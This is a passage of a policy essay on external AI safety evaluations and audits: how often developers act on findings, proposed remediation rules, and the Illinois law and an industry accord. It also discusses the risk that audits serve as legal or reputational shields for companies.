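The study shows that companies publicly accounted for 14% of the significant findings, but the share they acted on could be much higher. A developer might have fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. It might have had good reason to stay silent, since describing a repaired safeguard can help people who want to attack it. The evaluator may also have told the company before publication, in which case a fix could be part of the original release. Companies may also have had good reason not to act on some findings, such as those that were wrong or concerned a model about to be retired.

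That is still a poor record for someone deciding whether to trust a model. A customer who reads that an evaluator got past a chatbot's safeguards in March usually can't tell whether the same method still works in June. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the tests behind the 154 findings on current versions of the models. If most of the problems were gone, that would mean companies had responded without announcing it, or had at least improved their models for other reasons.

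Other evidence suggests that a finding's effect depends on who receives it and what they can do about it. In the Gujarat experiment, plants cut their emissions when more accurate audits went to a regulator that could punish them. METR had no power to punish Anthropic, but its questions led the company to correct parts of its sabotage risk report. The corrections were useful, but correcting a document is easier than retraining a model or delaying a release.

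The Belfer researchers compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. For example, a rule could give a developer 60 days to fix a significant problem, dispute the finding or explain why it accepts the risk. The assessor would then test the model again. If the developer disputed the finding, outsiders would know that it had and why.

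The accord and the Illinois law each contain part of this. The accord requires a board committee to ensure that the company fixes problems, but outsiders won't necessarily hear about it. In Illinois, the auditor must recommend improvements where it finds a deviation, and the public can read any recommendations that aren't redacted. The law doesn't require the developer to reply to them, though next year's auditor could check whether the developer had acted.

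### Assessment as a shield

Critics worry that an outside assessment can protect a company more than it protects the public. For example, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body some protection against lawsuits over injuries. If a certified developer's model then helped someone cause harm in a way the certifier had not considered, the certification might still have made the victim's lawsuit harder to win.

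Even without special protection, a developer can use a clean report to argue that it took reasonable care. The Illinois law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly described its safeguards as effective could cite a favourable audit as evidence that its mistake was reasonable. This would be fair if the auditor had tested the safeguards thoroughly, but much less so if it had checked only that the company had a written policy. The law doesn't reduce people's rights under other laws, so an audit gives no general immunity.

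A company can also benefit from good publicity, sometimes before any assessment. When the accord was signed, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu reported. The companies then had more than two months before they agreed on a date for hiring auditors. If legislators conclude from such praise that the problem is under control, a weak pledge could delay a stronger law.

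One argument for even a weak assessment is that it builds what a stronger system would need. The company has to organise its records, decide who is responsible for each control and appoint people to deal with the assessor. Assessors learn how frontier companies work, and they may train staff who later work for a regulator. METR's work gives this argument some support, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in 2026 than for METR's first review in 2025. But Anthropic chose to give that access and could still withdraw it.

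An audit's most lasting benefit may be the records it leaves. If an Illinois auditor warns in 2028 that a developer's monitoring is weak and a model causes a disaster in 2030, the developer should still have the unredacted report, and investigators could find out whether the developer had known about the weakness. A director whose board committee receives the assessor's findings will also find it harder to claim that nobody warned the company. A report can therefore influence how managers behave even if the public never reads it.

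Weak requirements don't necessarily grow stronger. In New York City, employers' bias audits still have no pass mark more than three years after enforcement began. Improving a weak scheme probably depends on someone outside the industry being able to see its results and having the authority to change it. Illinois meets this condition better than the accord does, because its emergency management agency must report to the legislature each year from 2029 and can recommend changes to the law.

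Legislators can also make assessments less useful as shields by tying any legal protection to how the company responded to the findings. A developer that paid for an audit, received a serious warning and released its model unchanged would get no protection from the audit, while one that fixed the problem and had an assessor confirm the fix could reasonably ask a court to consider that.
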